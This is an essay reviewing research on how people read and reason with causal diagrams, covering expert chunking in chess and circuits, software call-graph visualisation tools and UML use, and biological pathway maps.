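People's judgements usually move in the right direction but not far enough, according to Ambuehl and colleagues, who draw on a 2014 review by Rottman and Hastie. People also make systematic errors about screening off, the principle that the first cause in a chain gives no further information about the final effect once the middle variable is known. In a 2014 experiment by Rehder, people who had learned that three variables formed a chain thought the final effect was more likely if the first cause was present, even when they knew the state of the middle variable.

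Park and Sloman measured a similar error with common causes in 2013. In one of their examples, living in Africa leads people to wear both sunglasses and long sleeves. The diagram implies that once we know where someone lives, learning whether they wear long sleeves should not change our estimate of whether they wear sunglasses. But across several examples where both effects had the same explanation, such as strong sunlight, participants' average estimate for one effect fell from 75.8% to 66.5% when they learned that the other was absent. When the explanations differed, for instance because the sleeves protected against malaria, the estimate fell only from 75.1% to 72.0%.

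This suggests that people were reasoning sensibly about something missing from the diagram. Someone in short sleeves may live where the sun is weaker, and so may not need sunglasses either. But background knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because Rehder found the same errors with abstract variables. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) describes another possible explanation, in which people reason correctly if they have enough mental resources and make systematic errors if they don't.

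Readers do not fully accept that a missing arrow means no direct influence. They may be right to be cautious if someone has pruned the diagram. If the designer knows of a shared mechanism, such as sunlight, drawing it as a node would at least show readers what the diagram assumes.

People also tend to explain away less than the causal structure implies, as Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*. Someone who makes this mistake would still suspect eagles too strongly after finding foxes. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) puts the human effect at about 0.1, where zero means no explaining away, and finds a much stronger effect in most language models.

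People do better in simpler settings. Ambuehl and Thysen asked people to choose which of two causal models fitted some data. About two thirds consistently chose correctly when they had to realise that fixing the middle node of a chain blocks the influence of the first, but a third did not, even with only three nodes to consider.

### When a diagram makes decisions worse

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people how a new student could avoid gaining weight. Some saw a small causal diagram, some read the same information as text, and others saw only the question. A second experiment asked how a man with type 2 diabetes could keep it under control on an evening out. The researchers then repeated both experiments with new participants.

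| Question | Correct without extra information | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Weight, repeated | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Diabetes, people without the condition | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, repeated | 66.9% | 86.6% |

The diagram helped people with an unfamiliar question about diabetes but hurt them with a familiar one about weight. It also raised the share who felt very confident from 42% to 69% on the diabetes question and lowered it from 83% to 70% on the weight question. People with diabetes seemed to do worse with the diagram, but there were only 23 of them and the difference was not significant.

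People who read the text did about as badly on the weight question (82.7%), so the problem isn't specific to diagrams. In a later experiment, accuracy on a question about retirement savings also fell, from 70% to 58%, when people received causal information as either text or a diagram.

Some of the answers the researchers scored as correct were debatable. For the weight question, the correct answer was to maintain a healthy diet, and most of the extra mistakes people made with the diagram came from choosing a 30-minute walk every weekend. An arrow from exercise to weight doesn't show how little one short walk a week will do.

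People could use small diagrams of invented systems fairly well. When two of three switches sped up a conveyor belt, 92% correctly chose to turn on both. They had more trouble with a chain of aliens in which each had a 90% chance of passing a thought to the next. The best way to make the third alien think of ice cream is to put the thought in the second alien's head, which works 90% of the time. Starting with the first alien works only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, but 23% of people chose it. For this chain, more people answered correctly with text (79%) than with the diagram (70%).

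When the subject is familiar, people have to reconcile the diagram with what they already believe. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people four questions about health and money and had them explain their answers. Participants were right 61.6% of the time with no extra information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. Many considered their own preferences or how easy each option would be to carry out. Those who said they relied entirely on the diagram tended to do better than others who saw it.

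Familiar labels can even interfere with reading the arrows. In another of Mason's experiments, 81 people saw the same six-node diagram labeled with either letters or real variables, such as combat injuries, smoking and early death. The arrows alone gave the answer to every question. The average score for listing paths was 0.83 with letters and 0.61 with real variables. For naming causes, it was 0.96 with letters and 0.69 with real variables.

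### Simple diagrams and full ones

Removing everything irrelevant to a decision makes a diagram more useful. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) wrote questions on 12 everyday topics, such as buying a house or raising money for charity. The full diagram for each topic had 12 nodes and 12 to 16 edges. A simple version showed only the part that supported the correct answer. The table shows average accuracy in three experiments, with 300, 300 and 400 participants.

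| What people saw | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diagram | 59% | 66% | 54% |
| Full diagram | 60% | 65% | 59% |
| Simple diagram | 73% | – | 75% |
| Simple diagram plus two nodes and two edges | – | – | 63% |
| Full diagram with the relevant part highlighted | – | 81% | – |

The full diagrams made no significant difference to accuracy. Adding two nodes to the simple diagrams eliminated most of their benefit, even though Kleinberg and Marsh chose those nodes to help rule out a wrong answer. Highlighting worked well without removing any of the diagram, so the main difficulty seems to be knowing which part to use.

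However, this test favors simple diagrams. Whoever made them already knew the correct answer and showed only the causes that supported it, so a reader could do well by choosing the option that matched the diagram. A person exploring a new system has nobody to pick out the relevant causes for them. The results are therefore better evidence for tailoring an explanation to a known question than for making every diagram small.

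A simple diagram can also steer people towards a weaker intervention. In an earlier experiment with 263 people, one question involved a chain from food advertisements to a person's diet to their weight. Changing the diet directly is more likely to work if each link in the chain is uncertain. Without a diagram, 96% chose to improve the person's diet and 1% chose to skip the advertisements. With a diagram of only the three-node chain, 55% chose diet and 44% chose the advertisements. A larger diagram that also showed other influences had a smaller effect, with 85% choosing diet and 12% the advertisements.

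When another 800 people could choose how much information to see, they picked the simple diagram 42% of the time and the full one only 14%. They were right more often with the simple diagram (80% compared with 70%), though the people who chose each diagram, and the topics they chose it for, may have differed.

### Parallel routes and feedback loops

People often miss a route between two nodes, even in a small diagram. In *Identifying causal pathways with and without diagrams*, Corter, Mason and colleagues (2011) showed 60 people a diagram with five nodes and nine arrows and asked them to list every way one node could influence another. People found six of the seven routes on average, but only half found all seven. Fewer people found all seven when they were given the same information as text, 43% with one arrangement of the text and 24% with another.

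Almost all the mistakes were omissions, and longer routes were easier to miss. Across all three formats, people listed 98% of the direct links, 92% of the routes with two edges and 78% of those with three. They listed the only route with four edges 54% of the time. A second experiment with six nodes and ten arrows gave similar results. The participants had no time pressure and knew they had to find every route, so someone just trying to understand a diagram would probably miss more. The participants also didn't have to work out the total effect.

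Feedback loops add another difficulty because an effect returns to its cause. Suppose that rabbits raise the number of foxes with a weight of 0.6, foxes lower the number of rabbits with a weight of −0.5, and a landowner adds enough rabbits every year to raise their number by 1 unit. A reader who follows the arrow once will expect foxes to rise by 0.6. But the additional foxes eat some of the rabbits, which then support fewer foxes, and so on. If the influences are linear, the rise in foxes eventually settles at:

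0.6 ÷ (1 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

If the landowner instead kept the rabbits exactly 1 unit above their usual level, whatever the foxes did, the answer would be 0.6, because the arrow from foxes to rabbits would no longer matter.

The rules for screening off apply most simply to diagrams without loops. Ambuehl and colleagues explain that the usual way to handle a loop is to draw each variable separately for each period, so that rabbits this year affect foxes next year, which affect rabbits the year after. This removes the loop but makes the diagram larger, since two nodes followed over ten years become twenty.

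Four of Kleinberg and Marsh's 12 full diagrams contained a feedback loop, but their main results average over all the topics, so we can't tell whether the loops gave readers trouble. They also didn't ask people to work out what a loop would do.

### How large were these diagrams?

None of the experiments described here asked people to draw a causal conclusion from a diagram known to have more than 20 nodes. The largest diagram whose size was reported had 12. Kleinberg and Marsh's weight diagram may have been larger, since they simplified it from a British government map of obesity with over 100 nodes. These experiments don't include studies of interactive software for causal analysis, which may have used larger diagrams.

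The experiments also did not increase the number of nodes while keeping the question the same, as Yoghourdjian and colleagues did for shortest paths, so they can't show at what size causal reasoning breaks down. But people made causal reasoning mistakes on diagrams with far fewer than the 50 to 100 nodes at which they start to fail at finding shortest paths.

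## How do experts read diagrams that defeat beginners?

Experts recognise familiar groups of parts where beginners see separate symbols, so they can take in more of a diagram without having a larger working memory. They also know what a layout usually means and which parts to expect. Most of this advantage disappears when researchers shuffle the parts.

### Chess players

Psychologists first studied this skill in chess. In the 1940s, De Groot found that masters were far better than weaker players at remembering a position from a real game after seeing it briefly, though they did not look much further ahead or consider many more moves.

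Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied how masters remember so much of a position. Players saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In a second task, they copied a position that stayed in view, but they couldn't look at both boards at once. Chase and Simon assumed that the pieces a player placed after a single glance at the original position formed a chunk. Players usually placed these pieces less than two seconds apart, so Chase and Simon treated a longer pause in the memory task as the start of a new chunk. Pieces in the same chunk tended to be related. For instance, one defended the other, or they stood close together.

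Chase and Simon concluded that chess masters remember about as many chunks as beginners, around seven, but that the masters' chunks hold more pieces. They tested only three players, and their one master was out of practice.

In *Chunks in expert memory*, Gobet and Clarkson repeated the experiment with four masters, four intermediate players and four novices. Each position had about 25 pieces. Some positions came from real games, and others had the same kinds of pieces shuffled around the board.

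| Pieces recalled correctly | Masters | Intermediate players | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positions | 70% | 45% | 17% |
| Shuffled positions | 22% | 17% | 14% |

A chess master remembered 17 or 18 pieces from a real position but only five or six from a shuffled one. The differences between groups of players on shuffled positions were not significant. If masters had better memories in general, they should have had a large advantage on both kinds of position.

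### Fewer chunks, but larger ones

Later experiments raised a problem for Chase and Simon's theory. Giving players another task before they rebuilt the board did little harm to their recall, but it should have made them forget most of the position if they kept the chunks only in short-term memory.

Gobet and Simon proposed template theory in 1996 to explain this. A template is a large familiar pattern with slots for the details that vary. For example, if a player recognises a common opening in which most pieces are on their usual squares but one bishop could be on either of two, the player only has to note where the bishop is. According to the theory, people can fill a slot in long-term memory quickly, while learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. The theory also lowers the estimate of how many chunks people can keep in visual short-term memory from seven to three.

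Gobet and Clarkson tested this by having the same players use a computer screen and physical boards. On the screen, players at every level recalled fewer than three chunks on average. The masters' largest chunks typically had about 15 pieces, three times as many as the largest chunks of Chase and Simon's master. With real positions on physical boards, masters and intermediate players seemed to recall between four and five chunks. The masters' largest chunks were half as big as on the screen.

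Gobet and Clarkson think the physical boards broke up large chunks because a hand can hold only a few pieces, so players had to pause to pick up more. This is plausible, since players remembered as many pieces with either method. But the two-second rule is only a rough way to find chunks. A player might place two chunks without pausing, which would make the chunks look larger and fewer. Gobet and Clarkson also ignored pieces that players placed singly, because most looked like guesses. So the evidence that masters have larger chunks is stronger than the evidence for a limit of exactly three.

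Asking experts to mark their own chunks may not work well. When Gobet and Clarkson asked players to circle meaningful groups in real positions, the groups averaged 3.9 pieces, while the chunks players used when copying averaged 9.8. The players interpreted "meaningful" in different ways, and many were losing interest by then. A designer who wants to know how experts divide up a diagram may learn more by watching them redraw it.

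### Recalling a circuit

A circuit diagram resembles a causal diagram more than a chessboard does, because lines connect its symbols and a change in one part affects others. Egan and Schwartz (1979), in *Chunking in Recall of Symbolic Drawings*, ran three experiments to test whether electronics technicians remember circuit diagrams in chunks.

The first study tested one experienced technician, who saw each circuit diagram briefly and then recalled it from memory. The technician tended to recall the symbols in functional groups, each representing parts that work together to do a job, such as amplifying a signal.

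Designers often draw functionally related symbols close together, so someone who knew nothing about electronics might also recall them in clusters. Egan and Schwartz therefore repeated their analysis with invented groupings. If the technician had simply been remembering one part of the page at a time, the invented groupings should have fitted the recall about as well as the functional groups, but they did not.

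In the second experiment, technicians recalled real circuits better than novices did, and the first chunk they recalled was larger on average. They had no advantage when the symbols were scrambled.

The third experiment varied how long people studied the circuits. With more time, people recalled larger chunks but not more of them. We would expect this if the number of chunks has a fixed limit and people use the extra time to add symbols to existing chunks.

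### Seeing or guessing?

Egan and Schwartz also found that technicians did better than novices at filling in circuits that neither group had seen. This weakens the chunking explanation, because it means technicians can get some symbols right without remembering them. Someone who recognises a circuit as a power supply, for instance, can expect it to contain parts that turn alternating current into direct current and smooth the result.

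Even a modest ability to guess could inflate the recall scores. Suppose a technician remembers a share *s* of the symbols and correctly guesses a share *g* of the rest. The total recalled is then:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

If a technician remembered 40% of the symbols (*s*) and correctly guessed 25% of the rest (*g*), the score would be 55%. In a circuit of 20 symbols, the technician would get 11 right, eight from memory and three by guessing.

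We can't tell from the scrambled circuits whether experts recognise a circuit or guess it, because scrambling makes both harder. The functional groups don't help either, since a person guessing from knowledge of electronics would also fill in symbols by function.

The chess copying task gives better evidence for perception, because players could look back at the board and had little reason to guess. When they looked for less than three seconds, 67% of the masters' chunks had at least four pieces, compared with 12% of the novices'. One intermediate player placed 11 pieces after looking for 1.83 seconds. Experts therefore seem to see large groups, at least in chess. With circuits, technicians probably use both perception and guessing.

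Informed guessing is often useful when the diagram stays in view, because it suggests where to look next. It becomes a problem when the diagram differs from the usual pattern and the expert doesn't check. An ecologist who expects foxes to reduce the number of rabbits might not notice that the diagram has no arrow from foxes to rabbits.

### What the layout tells an expert

A circuit determines which symbols have to be connected, but the designer can choose where to put them. Designers can use these choices to show structure that the official symbols don't, which Petre and Green called "secondary notation". They interviewed five engineers, each with over ten years' experience in digital electronics, and found that experts and novices differed especially in how well they used secondary notation.

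Oberlander (1995), in *Grice for graphics*, reproduces two of Petre and Green's drawings of the same circuit. Both show the right connections, but the second is misleading in several ways:

- The designer has arranged unrelated components symmetrically, as if they belonged together.
- Components that do belong together are far apart.
- Some wires take convoluted routes, and one has extra bends left over from earlier edits.
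- Two logic gates look like a flip-flop, a standard circuit that stores a single bit, although they aren't one.

Experts are especially prone to the last mistake, because they might recognise the familiar shape of a flip-flop and move on, whereas a beginner who has never seen one would have to trace the wires.

Oberlander explains these mistakes with an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners assume speakers are trying to be helpful. If somebody says a man got on a horse and rode away, we assume he got on first, even though "and" doesn't mean "and then". Readers likewise assume that a designer had a reason to put two symbols side by side, so a correct drawing can still give them a false belief.

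Automatic layout can therefore mislead experienced readers, who may think trapping and eagles are related when the program put them side by side only because there was room. Marks and Reiter tried to prevent this with a program that checks its own network diagrams for misleading cues, such as a thicker outline on a box that isn't special. A designer can also cancel a cue with a note, such as one saying that distance has no meaning.

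Petre (1995), in *Why Looking Isn't Always Seeing*, concludes that whether a notation is textual or graphical matters less than how well it supports the conventions experts expect. The electronics experts Petre and Green observed usually chose a strategy that suited the question. Blackwell, Petre and colleagues report that the novice LabVIEW programmers who overlooked grouping on the page were also less consistent, and sometimes changed strategy halfway through a task.

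The experts and novices in that comparison worked in different fields and used different notations, so some of the difference may come from LabVIEW itself. But people clearly have to learn even conventions that seem natural. *Correction: A Picture is Worth 84.1 Words* describes Bishop's 1977 account of teaching children in a non-Western culture. The children had trouble understanding perspective, reading comic strips from left to right and seeing a still figure as moving, so pictures helped them much less than one might expect.

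### Programs that learn circuit chunks

Computer models show how a learner could acquire chunks from examples. In *Learning Perceptual Chunks for Problem Decomposition*, Lane, Cheng and Gobet (2001) taught six people to solve circuit problems by drawing each resistor as a rectangle whose width showed the current and whose height showed the voltage. The researchers then trained a program, CHREST+, on the same series of circuits. The program stored patterns from these circuits and linked parts of circuits to the matching arrangements of rectangles.

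The program had learned 72 chunks before it reached a test circuit with nine resistors, which it divided into four parts. If people used the same four parts, they should have paused before drawing each one. The researchers identified 19 of the 24 pauses predicted across the six people.

The program's chunks depended on its training. After training on only a single resistor, it treated all nine separately, and after more extensive training it needed only two chunks. The people all had the same training, however, so they may have chosen the four parts because of how the circuit looked. A stronger test would train two groups of people on different circuits and see whether they divided the same new circuit differently.

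In *Human Learning of Schemas from Explanations in Practical Electronics*, Kieras (1991) tested whether learning the parts helps people understand the whole. Engineering students studied vacuum-tube circuits, chosen because few students still knew them. Some first learned simple circuits, such as an amplifier, that were part of the more complex ones. Each circuit came with an explanation of how one change led to the next, and students then answered questions about how the circuit behaved.

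Learning the simple circuits generally helped, but Kieras called the benefit "surprisingly mild". The experiment is especially relevant to causal diagrams because students answered questions about how a mechanism behaves. It suggests that knowing the parts doesn't immediately make a complex mechanism easy to understand. Kieras noted that students in a classroom may have only an hour or a day to learn a circuit before meeting it inside another, which may be too little time for it to become a familiar unit.

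### What the skill requires

The first requirement is that the same parts recur across diagrams. In the countryside diagram, rabbits increase both foxes and eagles, while eagles reduce foxes. Biologists who study gene networks often see this arrangement and call it an incoherent feed-forward loop. Someone who recognises it can treat the three nodes as a unit. They know at once that the two routes from rabbits to foxes have opposite effects, and that they need to check which is stronger. Experience helps much less if every diagram has a new arrangement. It isn't obvious whether the circuits inside neural networks have enough recurring parts for people to learn.

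Conventions also have to be consistent. An engineer can learn that signals usually run from left to right only if most designers draw them that way. Many force-directed layout programs start from random positions, so they may draw the same graph differently each time. A reader who has learned to recognise a group of nodes by its shape may not recognise it in the next drawing.

Feedback probably matters too, because without it people can keep practising the same mistake. Lane and colleagues showed learners the correct answer after every problem, and a technician can find out whether a repaired circuit works. Someone who draws a wrong conclusion from a causal diagram may never find out that it was wrong. But none of these experiments compared practice with feedback to practice without it, so there is less evidence for this requirement than for recurring parts.

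The amount of practice needed depends on the skill. Lane and colleagues' learners were dividing circuits into sensible groups after 15 minutes of instruction and a few dozen problems. Petre and Green's engineers each had over ten years of experience. The interviews don't show how much of it was necessary, but a person who sees a new kind of diagram only a few times a year will probably keep reading it like a beginner.

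## What happened when programmers were given diagrams of large software?

Programmers rarely used diagrams of whole programs in their everyday work. In one experiment, programmers did far better with a diagram that showed only the code relevant to their question. Diagrams of whole programs did help in two other experiments, partly because people could use them to find the small part they needed.

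### Where the thousands of nodes come from

Programmers divide code into methods, which are named pieces that each do one job. A method can run another method by calling it. In a call graph, each method is a node, with an arrow to every method it calls. A call graph is therefore a simple causal diagram whose arrows have no signs or strengths. A dependency diagram shows larger parts, such as classes (groups of related methods and data), with an arrow from each part to those it relies on. A change therefore spreads against the arrows, from a part to those that rely on it.

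The file-sharing program Azureus has 4,656 classes. With just five methods per class, its call graph would have over 23,000 nodes, more than 200 times as many as in the graphs where people fail to find shortest paths.

Many paths in a call graph can never occur when the program runs. For example, programs often send messages through a shared channel called an event bus. If 30 methods send messages through a bus to 40 receivers, the call graph has 30 × 40 = 1,200 routes from sender to receiver. But if each sender's messages affect only two receivers, only 60 of those routes are real. The arrows don't show which 60, a problem that bundled edges also have.

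### What programmers want to know

LaToza and Myers (2010), in *Developers Ask Reachability Questions*, studied programmers' questions about which code of a certain kind can run before or after a given point in a program. One programmer, for instance, wanted to know which events caused part of the program to update.

They first watched 13 programmers make changes to jEdit, an unfamiliar text editor with about 55,000 lines of code. Half of the changes contained a bug, and half of those bugs involved a reachability question. Usually the programmer had made a false assumption without checking it. One assumed that a method was fast enough to run more often, but it triggered an extremely slow operation four calls later. When the mistake was about what happened earlier, the relevant code was on average fewer than two calls away. The hard part was working out which of the possible calls could really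 happen.

In a survey, 460 Microsoft developers reported asking questions of this general kind more than nine times a day. The most common and most difficult was "What are the implications of this change?" Neither more experienced developers nor those who had worked on the same code for longer found the questions significantly easier.

LaToza and Myers also watched 17 Microsoft developers at work. They looked at the five longest debugging episodes and the five longest investigations of a possible change. Nine of the ten centred on a reachability question, and these took between 11 and 83 minutes. One developer spent 66 minutes finding the code that produced an error message.

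These times are not typical, since they come from the longest episodes and the researchers had encouraged people to choose unfamiliar code. But programmers often have to work on code they didn't write, and anyone reviewing code written by an AI probably has to ask the same questions.

### Showing only the relevant calls

*Visualizing Call Graphs* (LaToza and Myers) describes REACHER, a tool that searches the call graph and draws only the relevant methods. In one example, a programmer spent 40 minutes working out how one method could run without another running first. She had written the code, but 96 paths connected the two methods, some of them 13 calls long. REACHER would have started with a diagram of three methods and shown the steps between them on request.

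Twelve people each answered six reachability questions about jEdit, three using only Eclipse, a popular program for writing code, and three using REACHER as well. They answered 28 of 36 questions correctly with REACHER and 5 of 36 without it. They also took less time with REACHER, an average of 7.2 minutes compared with 11.1, even though the researchers stopped them after 15 minutes.

This is a large improvement, but the questions were the kind REACHER was built to answer. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the diagram and how much from the search. A plain list of the methods on each path might have helped nearly as much.

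Some people had trouble even with these reduced diagrams. Overlapping edges and zigzagging paths caused some of the eight failures. REACHER drew edges entering a method on the left and leaving on the right to show direction, but participants didn't notice this convention, and one asked for arrows.

Three other tools for exploring code did less well. LaToza and Myers mention an earlier experiment, also on jEdit, that found no significant benefit from any of them.

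### Drawing the whole program

Two other teams tested pictures of entire programs. *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension through Trace Visualization* (Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen, 2009) used Extravis, the team's tool for displaying execution traces, which record every call a program makes during a run. Extravis shows a trace in two linked views. One arranges the program's parts in a circle and joins them with bundled edges, and the other shows the calls in order. The traces came from two short runs of Checkstyle, which checks the style of Java code, and contained 31,260 and 17,126 calls.

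*Software Systems as Cities* (Wettel, Lanza and Robbes, 2011) tested CodeCity, which draws each class as a building and each package, or group of classes, as a district. Classes with more methods get taller buildings. Half of the participants worked in industry.

In both experiments, a comparison group used Eclipse without the new tool. In the CodeCity experiment, this group also had a spreadsheet of measurements such as the number of methods in each class.

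| | Extravis | CodeCity |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 41 |
| Size of program | 310 classes | 1,320 or 4,656 classes |
| Score without the tool | 12.5 out of 24 | 4.8 out of 8 |
| Score with the tool | 17.9 out of 24 | 6.0 out of 8 |
| Time without the tool | 77 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Time with the tool | 60 minutes | 36 minutes |

Extravis raised scores by 43% and cut time by 22%, while CodeCity raised scores by 24% and cut time by 12%. All four differences were statistically significant. However, each tool's designers ran its experiment, and both totals exclude tasks on which the tool did badly.

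The largest gain with Extravis was on a narrow question that asked for the calls between a given class and a given type of check. The average score rose from 1.6 to 3.5 out of 4. People often answered the question by highlighting only the calls between those two parts, so they had much less to read than the diagram of the whole program.

Extravis users did worse when they had to explain how Checkstyle handles a warning, scoring 2.8 compared with the other group's 3.1 and taking longer. Cornelissen and colleagues think the question gave Extravis users no clear place to start in the trace. The totals omit this task and the next one because some people ran out of time. With both included, the Extravis group would still be about 30% ahead.

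The Extravis group also had a trace of what the program did when it ran, which the other group lacked. Cornelissen and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the trace's precision, so a searchable list of the same calls might also have helped.

CodeCity did best on questions that needed an overview. In one, people had to work out which classes a change to a given class might affect and how widely those classes were spread through the program. On the larger program, they averaged 0.54 out of 1 with CodeCity and 0.04 without it. For precise questions, such as which three classes had the most methods, the spreadsheet was about as accurate and slightly faster.

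Wettel and colleagues left one task out of their results. It asked for the three classes with the longest methods on average. Of the 22 CodeCity users, 19 scored zero, while 15 of the 19 people with a spreadsheet got full marks. The researchers excluded the task because CodeCity users would have needed advanced features that nobody had taught them. That is a fair explanation, but including the task would cut CodeCity's lead from 24% to about 6% and its time saving from 12% to about 3%.

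Results can also depend on the program and the details of the tool. Cornelissen and colleagues describe an experiment by Quante with 25 students, in which graphs built from program runs helped with one program but not significantly with another. In *Comparing Trace Visualizations*, Fittkau, Finke and colleagues (2015) found that people gave more correct answers about one program with a different trace tool, ExplorViz, than with Extravis. In *CodeCity*, an experiment with 24 people, Moreno-Lumbreras, Minelli and colleagues (2021) found that a virtual-reality version of the city was much faster to use than the on-screen version, with similar accuracy.

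### Diagrams at work

These experiments don't show whether programmers would choose to use such diagrams in their jobs. The best evidence on that concerns the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagram types for software that dates from the 1990s. Petre (2013), in *UML in Practice*, interviewed 50 professionals from 50 companies:

- 35 did not use UML.
- 11 used parts of it informally, for as long as it was useful.
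- 3 used it to generate code automatically.
- 1 added it afterwards to satisfy managers or clients.
- None used it throughout their work.

The 11 informal users mostly drew small diagrams to help them think or to discuss a design with others, and often threw them away afterwards. One said a whiteboard and a digital camera were enough for 95% of their needs. By contrast, another interviewee described a diagram of a company's entire software that filled many pages and took several days to present.

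Petre recruited the interviewees through contacts and mailing lists, so the proportions may not hold for programmers in general. In a 2007 survey by Forward and Lethbridge, which Petre cites, 52% of 113 practitioners used UML. But people who say they use UML may use very little of it. One of Petre's interviewees recalled a workshop where about 47 of 50 people said they used UML, and guessed that 45 of them borrowed only bits of it.

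People also understand UML diagrams less well as the diagrams get larger. *On the Impact of Size to the Understanding of UML Diagrams* (Störrle, 2016) reanalysed data from 78 people and found a strong negative correlation between diagram size and performance. Störrle measured size by counting shapes, line segments and separate text labels, so a diagram with seven boxes could have a size of about 30. People may have done worse on larger diagrams partly because those diagrams covered harder material.

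In a 2014 talk, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Störrle reported that the layout of UML diagrams affected understanding, and that novices benefited more than experts from a good layout. Earlier experiments had found that layout made little difference. Störrle suspects that people can cope with a bad layout when a diagram is small.

### Why the small diagrams got used

The simplest explanation for why programmers rarely use complete diagrams is that they usually have a specific question, and most of the diagram is irrelevant to it. LaToza and Myers describe a 2007 study by Cherubini, Venolia and DeLine in which developers made little use of detailed code maps hung on the walls near their offices. The maps showed too much about the rest of the code and too little about the task a developer was working on.

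At least three other explanations are possible. The first is that the diagrams were out of date. In Forward and Lethbridge's survey, 68% agreed that keeping models up to date with the code was a problem. This probably explains much of the reluctance to draw large UML diagrams by hand. But a program can generate a new diagram whenever the code changes, as REACHER does, and even an up-to-date call graph would have too many nodes to read if it were complete.

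Poor tools may also have put people off. Extravis, for example, was separate from Eclipse, so people had to switch between them. However, two of Petre's interviewees worked for companies that had invested in UML tools and training throughout the organisation, and only isolated groups in each company kept using it.

Finally, text may be good enough. In a 2002 survey that Petre cites, 30% of the developers who didn't use UML said they saw no benefit in it. *Professional Use and Teaching of UML* also mentions its complexity and the time it takes as obstacles. Text and tables are good enough for some questions, since CodeCity was no better than a spreadsheet for finding the classes with the most methods. They seem much less adequate for reachability questions, given the score of 5 out of 36.

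I think relevance is the best explanation, because it also accounts for the small diagrams that people kept drawing. But none of these experiments compared a group given a complete call graph with a group given only the relevant part, so the evidence is indirect.

*Breaking the Bento Box* (2023) began with a study of 72 practising developers and presents ReachHover, a tool that shows the answer to a reachability question as a small tree beside the code.

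Tools that only answer questions still don't help when programmers don't think to ask. Most of the bugs that LaToza and Myers linked to reachability came from assumptions that programmers had not thought to check. The programmer who assumed that a method was fast could have found the slow operation with a search, but had no reason to look for it.

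## How did biologists draw and standardise large pathway maps?

Biologists made large pathway maps usable mainly by dividing them into smaller diagrams, arranging the parts by hand and agreeing on what each symbol means. Some recent maps also have a computer-readable model behind them, so people can search or analyse a map without reading all of it. There is much less evidence about how well people read the drawings.

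A programmer can generate a call graph from the code, but biologists have to piece together a pathway map from published experiments. Even a map too large to read can therefore be useful as a record. A cell has thousands of kinds of molecule, which affect one another in several ways. One protein may bind to another, alter it chemically, block it or make the cell produce more of it. Some readers want to follow a single pathway, while others want to see how it connects to the rest of the cell.

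### From wall charts to Kohn's map

By the 1960s, biochemists had printed wall charts of metabolism, the reactions by which a cell makes and breaks down its materials. These charts mostly show one substance turning into another. The pathways that control a cell are harder to draw because the same protein can take several forms and interact with many other molecules.

In 1999, Kurt Kohn of the US National Cancer Institute published a map of the molecules that control cell division and repair DNA. *Challenges for automatically extracting molecular interactions from full-text articles* reports 115 molecules and 203 interactions, apparently for the cell-division part alone. Most people in the 2020 experiment failed to find shortest paths in graphs of about that size and density.

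Kohn made the map easier to search by showing each named molecule only once, a rule listed first in the National Cancer Institute's *How to read the maps*. Kohn, Aladjem and colleagues (2006) explain the other main rules in *Depicting combinatorial complexity with the molecular interaction map notation*. The mark at the end of a line shows the type of interaction, and a dot on the line stands for the interaction's product. If A binds to B, the dot between them stands for the pair A–B, and a line from the dot to C means that C binds to the pair. Kohn and colleagues also draw negative influences in red, so a reader can work out the sign of a path by counting its red steps.

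The drawback of showing each molecule once is that every line involving a common molecule has to reach the same spot. Kohn and colleagues therefore make exceptions for molecules that act similarly in many reactions.

### Could a biologist fix a radio?

Most biologists' diagrams were much less systematic. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagines biologists trying to repair a broken radio. It has about a hundred components, roughly as many as a fairly complex signalling pathway has molecules. The biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios and remove one part at a time to see what happens. They call one part the "Most Important Component" because removing it stops the music, until somebody finds a radio that works without it.

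The biologists can fix the radio if a part has visibly burnt out. They will probably fail if several parts are out of tune, because they couldn't see the problem in the parts or their connections. Lazebnik is nearly certain that an engineer could fix it, and attributes the difference to language. Biologists put a favourite protein in the middle of a diagram and join it to everything else with two-way arrows. In a radio schematic, every symbol has a fixed meaning and each component has its key values beside it, so an engineer can recognise familiar units, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen and calculate what it will do.

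Lazebnik also answers the objection that biologists know too little about cells to describe them so exactly, arguing that an exact description can show what is missing. For example, biochemists who measured reaction rates sometimes found that their calculations didn't match, which led them to an unknown enzyme (a protein that speeds up a reaction).

An engineer can usually get a device's diagram from its designer, but nobody designed a cell, so biologists have to work out the diagram themselves. Lazebnik half admits this weakness in his analogy when he jokes that the real radio is still broken partly because its diagram was lost.

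Later replies mostly concern experiments rather than drawings. *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?* describes a study in which Jonas and Kording tried the usual methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor and failed to fully understand it. This result supports Lazebnik's doubts about removing parts. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, argues that biologists can edit an organism's genome, much as a programmer edits code, without deeply understanding the whole system. If so, they can sometimes repair a cell without a good diagram.

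### Five proteins, 356 molecular forms

A radio component usually has a fixed set of connections, but a protein can change its partners and its chemical state. A protein with six sites, each of which can either carry a phosphate group or not, has 2⁶ = 64 forms. If any two copies can pair up, there are 2,080 possible pairs.

In 2005, Oda and colleagues published a map of the signals that start at the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR), a protein on the cell surface that can trigger cell growth. The map has hundreds of molecular forms and reactions. It is a "process diagram", which shows each form of a molecule separately, with arrows for the reactions that turn one form into another. Readers can follow a reaction easily, but to learn everything that one protein does, they have to find every copy of it.

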